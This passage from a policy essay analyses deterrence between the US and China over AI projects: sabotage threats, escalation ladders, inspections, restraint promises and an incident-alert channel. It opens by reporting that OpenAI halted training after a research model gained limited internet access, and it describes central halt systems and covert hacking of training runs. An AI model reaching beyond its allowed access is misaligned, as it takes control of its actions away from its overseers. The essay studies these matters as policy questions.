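A company can also stop work while its competitors continue, as OpenAI did in 2026. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

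No government is publicly known to have been threatening to sabotage OpenAI at the time, so one can only estimate what such a threat would have changed. In the earlier model, a laboratory might face a 23% accident risk and be considering an eleven-day pause. If it expects sabotage at a rate of 5% a month, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the accident risk by at least about 1.4 percentage points. If a crisis has raised the rate to 50% a month, the pause has to cut the accident risk from 23% to below 8%. A steady, moderate threat would therefore do little to prevent short pauses but would still discourage months of testing, while in a crisis even an eleven-day pause might seem too long.

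A laboratory that can't risk stopping also benefits less from the tests it still runs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there is little point in discovering that a system is unsafe if its developer can't stop.

Fear of sabotage might also make a developer give up safety measures that expose it to attack. A central system that can halt every job would be a tempting target for a hacker who wanted to stop the developer's work. Publicly announcing a pause could alert a rival that the developer had built something alarming, or that its safeguards had just failed. A frightened developer might still pause but tell nobody, and other laboratories would then be unable to learn from what had gone wrong. The developer would have a strong reason to announce the pause if the rival had promised to spare any project that stopped when it found a serious fault, and the developer believed the promise.

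## Measures that lower the danger of war and their effect on the threat

If two rivals make their standoff safer, they weaken threats that work through shared risk. If Schelling's climbers had spread gravel on the slope for better footing before they quarrelled, neither could have frightened the other by jumping around near the edge. A threat to disable the rival's project doesn't weaken in this way, because a corrupted training run is just as worthless when nobody fears a war.

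In the earlier example of two identical states, each gains 10 from its own dominance, loses 30 from the other's and loses 90 in a nuclear war. Washington offers to halt its project if Beijing halts too. Suppose an agreement cuts the risk that an attack leads to nuclear war from 5% to 1%.

| Chance that the attack ends the project | Risk of war | Beijing's response to the threat | Washington's gain from attacking if Beijing refuses |
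|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | Stops | 4.6 |
| 20% | 1% | Carries on | 7.3 |
| 50% | 5% | Stops | 16.0 |
| 50% | 1% | Stops | 19.2 |

When sabotage has an even chance of success, the agreement does not weaken the threat. When sabotage is weak, Beijing no longer stops its project under the agreement, and Washington has more to gain by attacking. Washington therefore launches an attack that the threat would otherwise have made unnecessary, with a 1% chance of nuclear war. This resembles the stability–instability paradox in nuclear strategy, in which states that think nuclear war is unlikely feel freer to start smaller conflicts.

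But real threats also fail because of misread messages and stubborn leaders. If the threat backed by a 5% risk would have failed more than one time in five, the agreement still lowers the overall chance of war.

### Agreed escalation ladders

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes several ways to keep a standoff over AI from growing into a general war. One is for each side to make clear the steps of escalation, from espionage up to missile strikes, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a cooling plant for the start of a larger attack. The paper also proposes keeping smuggled AI chips away from rogue regimes, because the threat of escalation deters only governments that weigh the consequences.

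A clear escalation ladder makes war through misunderstanding less likely, but it also removes some of the fear, because it gives governments places to stop safely that Schelling's slope lacks. If both governments know that sabotage of one power plant will bring sabotage of another and nothing worse, Washington can add pressure only by threatening to escalate further, and Beijing may not believe the threat. The lower steps also become more tempting, since the attacker knows in advance what retaliation to expect.

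Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to develop more ways of hacking AI projects, so that they don't have to use missiles. They point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which would help to hide many attacks. Hidden attacks conflict with the idea of an escalation ladder, because a victim can't respond to a step it hasn't noticed.

### Data centres far from cities

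During the Cold War the superpowers placed missile silos away from large towns, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the same for large data centres. A strike on a remote site would destroy the computers just as easily but kill fewer people than one on the edge of Shanghai, so the victim's leaders would be under less pressure to take revenge.

Moving data centres therefore does not weaken a threat of prevention, and it removes one of the attacker's best reasons to hold back. It does weaken a threat that relies on fear of war. If Washington demanded that Beijing halt alone, even a threat of sabotage with a 50% chance of success would need to carry about a 25% risk of war to work, and a strike on a data centre in an empty stretch of desert is unlikely to create that much risk.

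A state that moved its data centres away from civilians would have to pay for the move and would make itself easier to attack. If it cared only about deterring a strike, it would do better to build next to a hospital. A government has a good reason to move its data centres only if it thinks an attack is likely anyway, or values its citizens' safety more than the project's.

### Restraint in fortifying data centres

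In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither could hope to start a nuclear war and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that states will not fortify their largest data centres. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They fear that even a rumour of such a project could alarm a rival.

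If a rival doesn't put its AI project in a bunker, Washington can still threaten to stop the project by attacking it. If a bunker cut the chance that an attack would end the project from 50% to 20%, Washington would have to rely on the risk of war to back a threat that had worked without it. Leaving the site unhardened also gives a worried government more time, because it doesn't have to strike this year to avoid facing a hardened site next year. But the site stays exposed, so a government that panics can still attack it.

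The treaty is an imperfect model for this. The superpowers left their cities open to attack, but they kept missiles in submarines and silos so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. If superintelligence would bring the power that governments fear, a data centre resembles the missiles at least as much as the cities. This supports Mazarr's objection that MAIM leaves a first strike permanently attractive.

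States also have to stop terrorists from stealing trained models, so Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to repair known weaknesses in their computer systems. The same repairs would keep out foreign saboteurs. An understanding that forbade bunkers but allowed software repairs would push attackers toward missiles.

### Inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can use the threat of attack to demand inspections, which would help them spare data centres that only run consumer services. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest, more speculatively, that an AI system could examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the site was creating forbidden models, whereas a human inspector might learn and leak secrets.

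Good inspections would both make war less likely and strengthen the threat. In the earlier example with a known threshold, a threatener that caught 90% of violations and wrongly attacked 10% of compliant rivals had to threaten harm worth half the project's value. If inspections improved those figures to 99% and 1%, harm worth about 41% of that value would be enough.

Inspections reduce the temptation to attack only while their findings are reassuring. If inspectors report that the rival is three months from superintelligence, they may set off an attack that would not have happened without the report. Both governments would also have to trust any AI used as an inspector. Beijing might suspect an American AI of spying, and Washington might suspect its Chinese hosts of tampering with it.

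In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. This arrangement could show an attacker which data centres served an army, but it would not reveal whether a civilian laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion.

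Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which several states could use together to disable a project. A working switch would let states stop a project without an explosion or intrusion that someone could misread. But the project's owner would have to agree to install it, and would want to be sure that no rival could use it alone.

### Keeping others from attacking

Several writers take the perspective of the state that owns the project. Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection describes three ways such a state can avert an attack. It can protect the project so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure and reward its rivals, for example by sharing technology, until they prefer the status quo to an attack.

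Each way changes a different term in the inequality that described when a government would attack:

*s* × *p* × *L* > *q* × *W*.

Protection lowers *s*, the share of the danger that an attack would remove. A threat of retaliation raises *q*, the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war. Reassurance lowers *L*, the loss the attacker expects from its rival's dominance. In the original illustration, the government would attack at any risk of war below 10%. If protection halved *s*, that limit would fall to 5%, and if reassurance then halved *L*, it would fall to 2.5%.

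The three ways can also interfere with one another. For example, a state that hides its laboratories to protect them is less able to reassure its rivals by showing them what it is doing.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely mainly on protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against whatever new weapons a rival's AI produces. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many options as possible, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it.

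The strategy's advantage is that Washington could carry out most of it without Beijing's consent and without threatening to attack Chinese projects. It depends on defences keeping up with new weapons, which is plausible if Fearon is right that AGI won't end nuclear deterrence. But a government that expects its rival to gain overwhelming power will not find this very reassuring. The strategy also does not slow AI development, so it offers little protection against a Chinese AI accident that affects the United States.

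### Mazarr's restraint and resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists who use AI to design biological weapons.
- American intelligence would learn as much as possible about foreign AI programmes and watch for misuse and loss of control.
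- The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to act out of desperation.
- American society would prepare for attacks and accidents, with better-protected infrastructure, dispersed and hardened data centres, and plans for operating when systems fail.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important measure. He wants the United States to keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a surprise attack. His plan therefore still includes a threat, but the United States would carry it out only after an attack.

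The whole plan depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will come through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or weapons. Neither country would then gain total control at any single moment, so neither would have much reason to strike before it was too late. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also regard the competition as gradual.

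The rapid rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research makes a slow transition less certain. Mazarr could still be right, because a laboratory can speed up its research long before an army has a new weapon. But he accepts that beliefs matter at least as much as facts, and a government that saw research speeding up might act before it knew how slowly weapons would follow.

Mazarr also concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. If both countries hid and dispersed their AI facilities, as he recommends for the United States, neither would know as much about the other as his plan requires.

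### Promises that must survive a shift in power

Patell and Guest examine how Washington could make promises of restraint believable. By restraint they mean not threatening another country's survival, even if AI would let the United States do so easily. They think restraint would serve US interests because it could spare the country a preventive war. As a precedent, they note that Washington sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

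A public promise can bind a government because breaking it brings a penalty. Patell and Guest see two difficulties once AI brings overwhelming power. One, which they call the "power shift problem", is that a penalty that matters today may be trivial to a state that dominates everyone else. If the United States would lose 5 in reputation by breaking the promise but gain 10 from dominance, an aggressive government can make the promise, wait until it has the power, and break it. American voters also might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, which may not worry a country that no longer needs them.

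The other difficulty is the "type shift problem". A sincere president may leave office or come to enjoy the new power, so even if Beijing knew American intentions perfectly today, it would not know what they will be in five years.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. These avoid the problem of temptation, but they are harder to arrange. One of the more immediate measures they sketch is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave. This would help only if Beijing could check that the models followed the specifications and that Washington could not secretly retrain them.

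They think restraint is hardest to prove when everyone knows that the United States will get the decisive technology. Real governments are less certain. Suppose Beijing gives even odds to each of three claims: that AI can bring dominance, that the United States will achieve it, and that Washington would then use it to destroy China's independence. The chance that all three are true is 12.5%. If subjugation is as bad as nuclear war and an attack would remove half the danger, Beijing would attack at any risk of nuclear war below about 6%. Measures that halved its fear of American intentions would lower that limit to about 3%. If Beijing were already sure of the first two claims, the same measures would still leave the limit at 12.5%, down from 25%. The measures might need to last only until China expects to catch up.

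Reassurance can strengthen a threat as well as replace one. A rival gives way at a much lower risk of war if it believes the other side's promise to halt too. That promise is easier to believe than a future superpower's promise of mercy, because it takes effect before power has shifted and the rival can still restart its own project if it catches the other side cheating.

### Whether the danger exists without MAIM

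MAIM's proponents reply that the danger of war comes from the race itself. They recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They say their measures are meant to ensure that states do "not leave to chance" a situation they are already in, and they don't want the standoff to last for decades.

The Chinese case supports the claim that governments don't need a new doctrine to consider preventive attacks. It gives less support to the prediction that they will attack, because the United States did not, and China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964.

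The reply is a good defence of clear escalation ladders and inspections, which could prevent a mistaken war even if no government adopted MAIM. It gives less support to building up cyber weapons and leaving data centres exposed, because those choices make an attack easier. If Mazarr is right that Chinese experts don't yet see a decisive moment approaching, an American doctrine that treats one as imminent could also help persuade them that it is.

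### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to discuss a safety measure of their own. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their regular trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

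After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which commit the governments to exchanging views on risks and benefits but set no limits on either side's projects. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Those communications may matter more in a confrontation, because a channel between trade officials doesn't reach the people who command missile forces.

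The Trump administration's public support for the effort has been uneven. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that President Trump told the United Nations that week that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while his Treasury secretary was proposing a formal channel with China.

By mid-November, the U.S. and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had promised another exchange that month but had not given a separate date for it. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

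Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch major military operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If both governments keep to it, a leader will still be able to stop after an incident, before it becomes a war. The agreement may not cover most forms of sabotage, because a cyberattack on a data centre might not count as a major military operation.

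The incident channel should barely weaken either side's ability to coerce the other, since AI accidents were never a useful way to apply pressure. But it may calm a frightened government less than its designers hope, because a saboteur would also call its attack an accident. Suppose Chinese leaders are 91% sure that an intrusion is an American attack. If Washington would report an accident after 90% of real accidents and 30% of deliberate attacks, such a report lowers their estimate only to about 77%. A warning that arrived before China found the intrusion would be more convincing. To send one, Washington would first have to hear from the company, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how slow companies can be to report.
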